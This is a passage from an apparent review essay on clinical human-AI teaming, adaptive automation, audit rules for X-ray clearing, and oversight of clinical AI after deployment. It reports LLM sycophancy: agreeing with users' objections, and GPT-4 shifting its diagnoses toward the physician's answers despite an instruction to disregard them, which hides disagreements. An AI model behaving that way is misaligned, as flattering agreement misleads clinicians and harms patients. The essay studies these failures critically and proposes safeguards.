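Repair has two parts, noticing a misunderstanding and correcting it. In one of the cases used by Everett and colleagues, the patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold for a fever. The AI stated that the patient had a fever. When a physician objected, it agreed and correctly explained the difference between feeling feverish and having a fever, but it was the physician who noticed the error. LLMs also tend to agree with their users, so the AI might have agreed even if the physician's objection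 had been wrong. A proper test of repair would include false corrections and count how often the AI keeps its correct answer.

### The "tool to teammate" trial

Everett and colleagues tried to turn GPT-4 into a collaborator using only written instructions. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, critiqued each diagnosis, and invited the physician to discuss the case further.

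The researchers randomised sessions of up to five physicians to get the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Of the 70 physicians, 39 were still in specialist training.

| | Physicians | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, before seeing the AI's | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| The same physicians, after the AI's second opinion | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
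| AI alone | None | 30 | 87% |

No group worked without AI from start to finish. The 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who then revised them, so some of the rise to 82% may come from thinking again. The comparison between 75% and 85% avoids this problem because it involves different physicians.

The synthesis made this system more like a colleague than an ordinary chatbot, but we can't tell from the trial whether it helped. Physicians in the second-opinion group saw it automatically, those in the first-opinion group could ask for it, and nobody was randomised to work without it. The software also failed to display it in 10% of second-opinion cases. If anything, scores were slightly higher in the first-opinion group, where the synthesis was optional.

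Some of the physicians hardly used the AI as a discussion partner. In the second-opinion group, 14 of 43 wrote nothing to it beyond the case and their answers, compared with 3 of 27 in the other group. All 14 still changed some of their answers. Physicians in the second-opinion group were more likely to thank the AI or compliment its ideas, so some of them treated it socially like a colleague, but that doesn't show that they worked with it as a team. Each physician also worked with the AI without the nurses and other doctors who make up a clinical team.

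When the AI received the physician's answers before giving its own, its diagnoses and suggested next steps shifted towards them, despite the instruction to disregard them. Its next steps fully matched the physician's in 52% of the sample when it had received the physician's answers, and in 24% when it had not. The sample covered only two of the six cases, so the size of the shift is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

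This shift hides disagreements that a team needs to see. Suppose a physician is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and an independent AI would be right about 16 of those 20. Comparing the two opinions would expose 16 errors. If the AI copied the physician's answer half the time, the comparison would expose only eight. The physician would also find the AI more agreeable, and might trust it more.

A safer design would run the model's analysis and store the result before giving the model the physician's answers and asking for a comparison. This would prevent the model from copying the physician's opinion in its analysis, without relying on an instruction.

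### A simulated intensive care unit

In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) assigned 180 intensive care physicians and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital to 45 teams of four. Each team treated a mannequin simulating one of three emergencies: a heart attack with a disturbed heart rhythm, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and all participants had worked with it for at least six months.

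The researchers coded 9,850 actions and remarks from video to find out what a team member did immediately after getting information from the ventilator or a colleague, such as proposing a new explanation for the patient's condition or voicing a doubt. In the table, a positive z-value means that one behaviour followed the other more often than chance would predict. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

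| What happened next | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis after consulting the AI | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| New hypothesis after asking a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Speaking up after consulting the AI | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Speaking up after asking a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Better teams differed in how they used the ventilator's information, not in how often they consulted it. In one example, a team member rejected a suggested diagnosis by pointing to the low breath volumes on the ventilator's display. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that doubting a senior colleague is easier when the evidence comes from a machine, because the speaker feels less exposed. They also warn that people who "hide behind the technology" may stop voicing doubts of their own.

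The result for speaking up is more convincing than the result for new hypotheses. A rough test of the difference between 5.09 and 0.87 gives a z-value of about 3. The same test for new hypotheses gives about 1, so that difference between the two groups of teams may be due to chance. The paper prints p = 0.012 beside the value of 1.55, but the p-value should be about 0.12. These figures are also calculated as if the 9,850 events were independent, although events within one team are surely related.

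The negative values for colleagues don't show that asking a person suppresses thinking, because questions to a colleague often come in a series and the researchers looked only at the next event. If a doctor asks about the heart rate, then the drugs, and then proposes a diagnosis, the first question doesn't count as leading to the diagnosis. Someone reading a ventilator screen, by contrast, can take in several numbers at a glance, so a new idea may follow at once.

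The study was observational, so good teams may have been better at interpreting ventilator data. An ordinary ventilator with a clear display might have given the same support to a nurse who had doubts. The machine in the study also didn't converse or offer a diagnosis. An LLM that does both could encourage a nurse to speak up, or discourage the nurse from doing so by agreeing with the physician.

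### The argument over the word "teammate"

Gonzalez and colleagues defend calling an AI a prospective teammate. They argue that designers who use the term must settle who has authority over what, and that it doesn't imply the AI has human-like agency. *The AI Colleague* makes a more practical case for the word "colleague". People cite an AI's output, defer to it or overrule it, and a phrase such as "the algorithm says" can change who wins an argument. Training that treats the AI as just a tool may neglect these effects.

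*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) draws on shared mental models and transactive memory. Shaikh and Eppich want simulations to begin with a briefing on the AI's role and known limitations, so that staff learn what information it has and when to trust it. They also cite research in which people in teams with an AI exchanged less information than people in effective human teams do. If a team thinks by communicating, an AI could impair its thinking even when the AI's answers are good.

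Opponents think the word "team" implies more than AI can offer. *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the idea of clinicians and AI as a synergistic team "misleading", because human teams rely on shared understanding and similar ways of thinking. A doctor picks out a few clinically meaningful cues, while a model may use any pattern that happened to predict the answer in its training data. A clinician who thinks of the AI as a colleague may therefore be unprepared for an error that no doctor would make. Klein and colleagues raised the same difficulty in 2004, noting that people predict their teammates' behavior by considering how they themselves would think, which seldom works for machines.

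Sokol and colleagues would treat AI as a supporting tool with no special status. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* accepts that machines can act and influence people, but warns that treating their agency as equal to ours could mean abdicating human responsibility.

The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Gonzalez and colleagues also hold that an AI can't bear responsibility and that people must keep ethical authority, and their opponents don't deny that an AI changes how a team communicates. Whether AI "takes part" depends largely on the account of team cognition, though none of the three accounts makes it answerable for a patient. It can serve as a source in transactive memory without understanding anything, much as a reference book can. It takes part in interactive team cognition if its messages change the conversation, for better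 or worse. The shared mental models account is harder to meet, because the AI would have to keep an accurate picture of the task and of everyone's role.

It remains unclear whether calling an AI a teammate makes clinicians trust it more or blame themselves less. The trial by Everett and colleagues didn't test this, since both groups used the same collaborative system. An experiment could give clinicians identical software, described to half as a tool and to the other half as a team member, then compare how often the two groups follow planted errors and whom they hold responsible.

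### A nurse, a physician and an AI disagree

Suppose a woman recovering from bowel surgery takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Software that monitors her record for sepsis rates her risk as low, mainly because her heart rate is normal. Her nurse finds her clammy and vaguer than yesterday, but has not yet recorded this. The physician, on another ward, sees the low score and suggests waiting until morning.

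People who describe clinicians and AI as a team would ask what each member knows. The nurse knows how the patient looked yesterday and the physician knows what a beta blocker does, while the software has no information about the patient's mental state and may not account for the significance of the drug. A team with good transactive memory would put these facts together and see that the normal heart rate is not reassuring.

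Those who reject it would treat the score as a test result, and a test doesn't get a vote. Suppose the nurse's findings imply a 30% chance of sepsis, and the software flags 80% of patients with sepsis and clears 90% of those without. If the software and the nurse rely on different evidence, the chance of sepsis after a low score is

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 9%

That is still too high to leave until morning. If the software flags only 40% of septic patients who take beta blockers, the chance is 22%.

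With either approach, the physician comes to examine the patient. Calling the software a teammate may leave the nurse feeling outvoted two to one, and it lets the physician say afterwards that "the team" decided. Calling it a tool may lead staff to overlook that its score arrived before the telephone call and shaped it. On balance, hospitals should use the research on teamwork to design their procedures, but they have little reason to tell staff that the software is their teammate, because the word adds nothing to the procedures and blurs who is responsible.

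The example also shows a gap in how alerts usually work. *The AI Colleague* describes COMPOSER, a model that monitors more than 150 variables in emergency departments at UC San Diego Health and alerts a nurse, who assesses the alert and contacts a physician. The software starts this process, but a nurse who is worried when there is no alert needs an equally clear way to call for help.

### Authority, dissent and the limits of the AI

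Each consequential decision needs a named clinician with the authority to make it. In the example this is the physician, who has to know that the decision is theirs and have time to see the patient. This doesn't make the physician responsible for everything. Ong and colleagues call the clinician the "pilot-in-command", but they also cite the view from safety research that accountability can't rest with clinicians alone. If the hospital knew that the software performed badly in patients on beta blockers and told nobody, the hospital should be accountable for that.

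People can be reluctant to disagree with someone in authority, so teams need to protect those who do. The nurse should be able to call a more senior doctor without first persuading the physician or the software. The record should keep the nurse's concern, the AI's output and the physician's decision as separate, timestamped entries. Otherwise a later reader may see only the final plan and assume everyone supported it. Where the rules require a second clinician's opinion, the AI's agreement shouldn't replace it, particularly if the AI had already seen the first clinician's answer.

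Staff also have to recognise when a case is beyond what the AI can handle, because the system may not flag this. The nurse needed to be briefed that the sepsis score relies on heart rate and can mislead when a drug slows the heart. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not have helped. Ong and colleagues propose training staff with simulations in which the AI fails, similar to the 48 hours of simulator training that European pilots must complete every three years. Shaikh and Eppich also support such training, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish whether it improves care for real patients.

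Hospitals could measure this knowledge by pausing a simulation and asking each team member privately what information the AI lacks about the patient, and who makes the decision if someone disagrees with the AI. Researchers already pause simulations to test a team's awareness of the patient. If team members give different answers to the second question, the hospital has found a problem that a more accurate model would not fix.

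## Changing the AI's role as workload and risk change

A hospital can warn its staff once about a permanent weakness, such as a sepsis score that misleads in patients on beta blockers. Other problems come and go. A ward fills up overnight, a new scanner arrives, or the software starts making more mistakes. Adaptive automation deals with these by changing the machine's share of the work, in a loop with four steps:

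1. Software or staff measure something, such as the number of patients waiting or the share of AI decisions that auditors found wrong.
2. The measurement crosses a limit and triggers a change.
3. Work moves from people to the machine, or from the machine to people.
4. When the measurement has recovered, the work moves back.

Researchers developed the idea of shifting work between people and automation largely for cockpits, to relieve pilots when they were busiest. Hospitals can also use it to take authority away from software that may have become unsafe. These two uses can conflict when staff are overloaded and the AI is unreliable at the same time. Giving the AI more work may then be unsafe, but taking work back adds to the staff's load.

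### Ironies of automation

Adaptive automation was meant to solve a problem that predates clinical AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described chemical plants, power stations and aircraft in which engineers had automated normal operation and left an operator to watch for trouble. Designers who think people are unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which are usually the hardest.

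An operator who only watches also loses the skills needed to take over, because skills fade without use. A takeover usually requires more skill than normal operation, since something has gone wrong. The operator also needs to know the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must take over in seconds doesn't have time to build that understanding.

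Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for no more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

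Of Bainbridge's ironies, the one closest to clinical AI is about checking. A hospital that installs software because it decides better than people do can't expect a person to verify each decision by making it again. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. One of her remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift.

### What happens when the automation fails

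In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given function or extended to a later one in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then correlated the ranks. A correlation of 1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

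| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped in routine operation but hurt when people had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues found no moderate degree of automation that gave the benefit without the loss. But rank correlations measure only how consistent an effect is, so even a small loss would score −1 if it appeared with every increase in automation.

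The trade-off was sharpest when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. In clinical work, the boundary separates software that marks a shadow on an X-ray from software that recommends a CT scan. This boundary comes before the delegation boundary, because a clinician may still approve the scan.

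The evidence behind the figure of −0.90 is limited. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, and two of the meta-analysts had worked on both. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning distrust such predictions outside the laboratory and would rather derive design principles from studying complex systems directly. The finding is still a good reason to rehearse failures of software that chooses actions, but it is a poor basis for estimating how badly a radiologist would cope with one.

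### Ten minutes of manual work

The best-known test of a remedy is *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants flew a simple simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine instruments, and they had to catch engine faults that the software missed. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took back the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants who had been monitoring badly took it back, and in the third group nobody did.

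*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, reports figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all groups caught about 35% of the faults that the software missed. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two adaptive groups caught about 62%, while the group that never got the task back stayed at roughly 30%. The gain then faded, but in a further experiment a second manual period helped again.

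In an earlier study in the same collection, people who did the engine task entirely by hand caught over 75% of the faults, so the manual break restored only part of the detection lost with automation. Experienced pilots also caught fewer faults with automation, 55% compared with about 70% by hand, and they too improved after a manual period.

The experiment can't show why the break worked. Participants may have regained the habit of looking at the instruments, or they may have learned how often engines failed. If the second explanation is right, a hospital could get some of the benefit by showing radiologists cases the AI missed.

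The experiment is also weak evidence about triggers. The two adaptive groups improved about equally, but according to a companion paper, the performance-based group's standard was catching 57% of faults. Average detection was 35%, so most people would have fallen short of that, and the two groups would have had nearly the same experience. The experiment does support a scheduled return to manual work, which needs no sensor.

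### How much to automate, and for how long

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had participants control a changing process on a screen while also watching a gauge. They separately varied the computer's share of the control task (low, intermediate or high) and how much of the time the automation was on (20%, 40% or 60%, with manual control in between). They compared these conditions with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis that seems to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants and five levels of automation.

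The level of automation mostly determined how well people did the main task and how well they understood the situation. Low automation gave the best performance. Intermediate automation improved awareness but didn't improve performance or reduce workload. The time spent with automation mostly determined how heavy the workload felt and how well people watched the gauge. With longer periods of automation, the workload felt lighter and people watched the gauge better.

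That last result may seem to contradict the simulator study because the two measured different kinds of monitoring. Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether people noticed failures of the automated task, while Kaber and Endsley tested whether they noticed something else. Long periods of automation seem to free people's attention for other work and draw it away from the automation's mistakes. A radiologist whose software clears normal films might read complex scans better but become less likely to notice when it clears an abnormal one.

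The two factors also interacted. The best level did not perform best at the cycle time that was best overall, so a hospital can't choose the AI's role and the hours it is used separately and assume the combination will work.

### Newer evidence

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and safety measures, such as recovery from failures, by 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). It reduced workload by 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75).

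These averages deserve only modest weight. The comparison groups mix manual work with fixed automation, which pose different problems. Johnson also says Kaber and Endsley found that intermediate automation improved performance, but their abstract reports the opposite. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on AI that adapts to people. Only 11 followed people beyond a single episode, and only 10 modelled any uncertainty about the human, such as whether someone was relying on the AI too much. Researchers are now good at estimating attention and engagement, but they seldom test whether acting on those estimates helps. Most experiments on adaptive automation come from aviation or laboratory tasks, and none of the experiments described here moved work between clinicians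 and AI during patient care.

### What can trigger a change

Each kind of trigger has its own way of failing.

| Trigger | Clinical example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Many casualties arrive and AI starts ordering the X-ray queue | Fires when staff are coping, and misses events that nobody listed |
| Human performance | A radiologist misses several test films and gets more support | Reacts only after mistakes, which may be too rare to count |
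| Physiological signs | A rising heart rate suggests overload | The clinician may have run upstairs |
| Model's uncertainty | Many low-confidence cases in one day send all cases to clinicians | Does nothing when the model is confident and wrong |
| Changed patients or equipment | A new scanner suspends automatic clearing | Misses changes that nobody recorded |

The model's uncertainty already drives deferral case by case. Here it changes the AI's role for every case until conditions improve.

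The last trigger matters most for clinical AI, because software can get worse without anyone altering it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and the frequency of disease as possible causes. It recommends tracking the model's calibration, its performance in different groups of patients, missing data and how often clinicians override it. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because overrides may fall when the AI improves or when clinicians stop checking its output.

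According to Johnson, triggers based on the person's state gave the largest gains, while those based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent. Performance triggers also sometimes increased fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because people experience them as a reprimand. Johnson gives no effect size for each type, so this ranking can guide further research but does not justify physiological monitoring of doctors.

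Workload triggers should also respond to low workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that automation should do less then, because too little work can be as dangerous as too much. A hospital could have radiologists read more films without AI on slow afternoons, which would also protect their skills.

### Who switches

An adaptive system changes its own role, while an adaptable system leaves that change to its user. Designs in between let the software propose a change for a person to approve, or let a person reverse a change the software has made.

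One experiment in Morrison's collection compared switches people chose themselves with switches imposed on them. People could hand a tracking task to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. The researchers then replayed one person's pattern of switches to another person as if the computer had chosen it, so both had the same number of switches at the same times. Switching came with a slight loss of performance in both cases, but the loss was smaller when people chose for themselves. Performance also got worse as the number of switches rose. The analysis was preliminary, and a related experiment found no clear advantage for letting people overrule the system.

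If doctors set the AI's role themselves, an overloaded doctor may have no time to change it, and one who has lost track of what the AI is doing may not realise that a change is needed. For safety, any clinician who suspects a fault should be able to reduce the AI's authority immediately, but restoring it should require evidence and a named person's approval.

### X-ray clearing moved back to advice

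Suppose a hospital takes 300 chest X-rays every working day. The AI clears 90 of them alone, or 1,980 in a month of 22 working days, and radiologists read the rest. Each month radiologists also read a random 200 of the cleared films, mixed with others so that they don't know which ones the AI cleared. They normally find about one error (0.5%), meaning a film that showed something needing action.

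The hospital might set these rules:

| Change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Down to advice at once | New scanner or software update, for the films it affects |
| Down to advice after an audit | Four or more errors in the monthly 200 |
| Back to clearing alone | At most five errors in 1,000 films that the AI would have cleared, and a named radiologist approves |

If the error rate stays at 0.5%, chance alone produces four or more errors in about 2% of audits. If the rate rises to 2%, the first audit has a 57% chance of detecting the problem, and the first two together have an 81% chance. Until then, about 40 patients a month get a wrong all-clear, up from 10. Audits are too slow to be the only safeguard, so the hospital shouldn't wait for errors to appear after a known change. In the London mammography study, for example, the AI's recall rate differed markedly between two models of X-ray machine.

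Separate limits for moving the AI down and back up reduce how often its role flips back and forth. Suppose the hospital used a single limit, moving the AI down after three or more errors in 200 and back up after two or fewer. If the true error rate stayed at 1%, the AI would change roles about five times a year by chance alone. With the limits in the table, it would change roles less than twice a year.

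Even under the stricter limit, a hospital that keeps testing will eventually pass, because each batch of 1,000 films has about a 7% chance of passing at a true rate of 1%. After a failed attempt, the hospital should find and fix the cause before testing again.

While the AI only advises, radiologists should record a first reading before they see its result. Otherwise automation bias could lead them to agree with its mistakes, and the AI would seem ready to return to its previous role when it was not.

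Radiologists must also read the returned films. At two minutes each, 90 films a day take three hours. If radiologists have only one spare hour a day, 60 films go unread daily, or 300 a week. If a new scanner takes a third of the films, returning only those would add just one hour of reading a day, but collecting 1,000 test films from it would take about seven weeks.

The hospital therefore has to keep three hours of radiologist time in reserve each day, perhaps by using research or teaching sessions that can be postponed, or arrange for outside radiologists in advance. This makes the AI's saving smaller than it first appears. Without the reserve, managers will be tempted to leave the AI in charge regardless of the audit results.

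### Clinical proposals

If the safety case proposed by Liu and Liu no longer holds, a hospital could downgrade the potassium software from A3 to A2, so that a doctor must approve its orders, or suspend it, so that it prepares no orders. Downgrading gives staff less extra work than suspending the software, but doctors may approve orders without checking them carefully. Downgrading therefore suits a staff shortage better than a suspected software fault.

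Ong and colleagues describe a similar procedure for pilots. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they do. They can only use this procedure if they notice that they are confused. In the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, the crew relied on automatic engine control without realising that they had set it wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

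Ong and colleagues therefore also suggest a minimum amount of unaided practice and unannounced breaks from AI to test whether clinicians can work safely without it. A break during real care needs safeguards because the patient has not agreed to be part of a test. Simulated or already reported cases would avoid that problem. Bainbridge's warning that adding artificial failures to an automatic system teaches people to distrust it also applies here.

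In *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, Kadem and Al-Khazraji (2025) propose a more ambitious approach, in which AI adjusts its behaviour to physiological signs of mental load and disengages when the clinician doesn't seem engaged enough. They would first test such systems in simulated hospitals, which is sensible because their paper offers a framework but no trial.

The disengagement rule could easily misfire. A doctor who accepts ten suggestions in ten seconds may have stopped thinking, or may have ten easy cases. If the doctor is rushing because the clinic is full, withdrawing the AI adds to their workload. Sending some cases to a second clinician would be safer, if one is available.

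### Oversight after launch

These rules work only if somebody keeps measuring once the software is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the AI afterwards.

Yesil's article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how its authors chose the studies or what they counted as formal. Yesil also takes the absence of reports as evidence that oversight "vanishes" when software goes live. Researchers often write up a project around its launch and may leave out a committee that meets monthly afterwards. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the share of deployments that report such arrangements could be as high as 22%. Utah's staged reduction of physician review shows that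 some deployments plan for oversight after launch.

The underlying concern is still reasonable. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, finds that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly assigned, and proposes specifying who does what at each stage and how to investigate incidents and tell patients about them. Some researchers, including El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) in their review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, now call this monitoring "algorithmovigilance", after pharmacovigilance, the tracking of a drug's side effects once it is on sale.

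For the X-ray software, the hospital would need to name who runs the monthly audit, who can suspend clearing on a Saturday night, and which manager pays for the extra readers. A supplier can report technical faults, but it shouldn't decide whether to restore clearing, because it has a commercial reason to keep its product in use.

### Objections and replies

The first worry is that changing the AI's role makes it less clear who is in charge. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, call unclear boundaries between human and AI decisions "authority confusion". For example, if the AI went back from clearing films to giving advice in the afternoon, a night radiologist who believes it is still clearing them may leave 90 films unread.

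Supporters reply that the system can display its current role and the reason for any change. In Johnson's review, adaptive systems that did so tended to fare better. But staff may not read a message on a screen, so hospitals can also keep the number of roles small, change them at shift handovers where possible, and have the outgoing doctor state the current role aloud. If the X-ray software fails safe, any film without a completed report stays in the radiologists' queue, so a misunderstanding causes a delay rather than a missed reading.

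Critics also point out that an AI tends to hand work back when staff have the least time, because it is most likely to encounter unfamiliar cases during an epidemic or after a major accident. Like the operators Bainbridge described, clinicians who take over will then have to deal with difficult cases they have not been following.

Reserve staff, regular manual practice and postponing routine work, such as X-rays for minor complaints, can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. For a task where someone must take over within minutes, a hospital may do better to keep a clinician involved throughout. Adaptive automation suits clearing routine X-rays, most of which can wait a few hours, better than adjusting drugs during an operation, where the anaesthetist needs to know the patient's condition before taking over from the software.

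The third objection is surveillance. A system that adapts to clinicians has to monitor them, and a hospital that records heart rates, eye movements or reading speeds could later use the data to discipline staff. People who fear this may change how they work, such as by lingering over easy films to look attentive, which would make the measurements useless for deciding when to change the AI's role. Cameras and microphones would also record patients who had not agreed to it.

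Hospitals can avoid most of this by measuring the work instead of individual staff. Queue length, patients per nurse and the AI's audited error rate are useful triggers that don't require anyone to wear a sensor. Moghaddam and Alipour note that records of clicks and edits intrude less than video or sound. If a hospital does measure individuals, it could agree with staff beforehand to delete the data after a short time and keep it out of performance reviews. The X-ray example needs only counts of films and errors, not data on any one radiologist's attentiveness.
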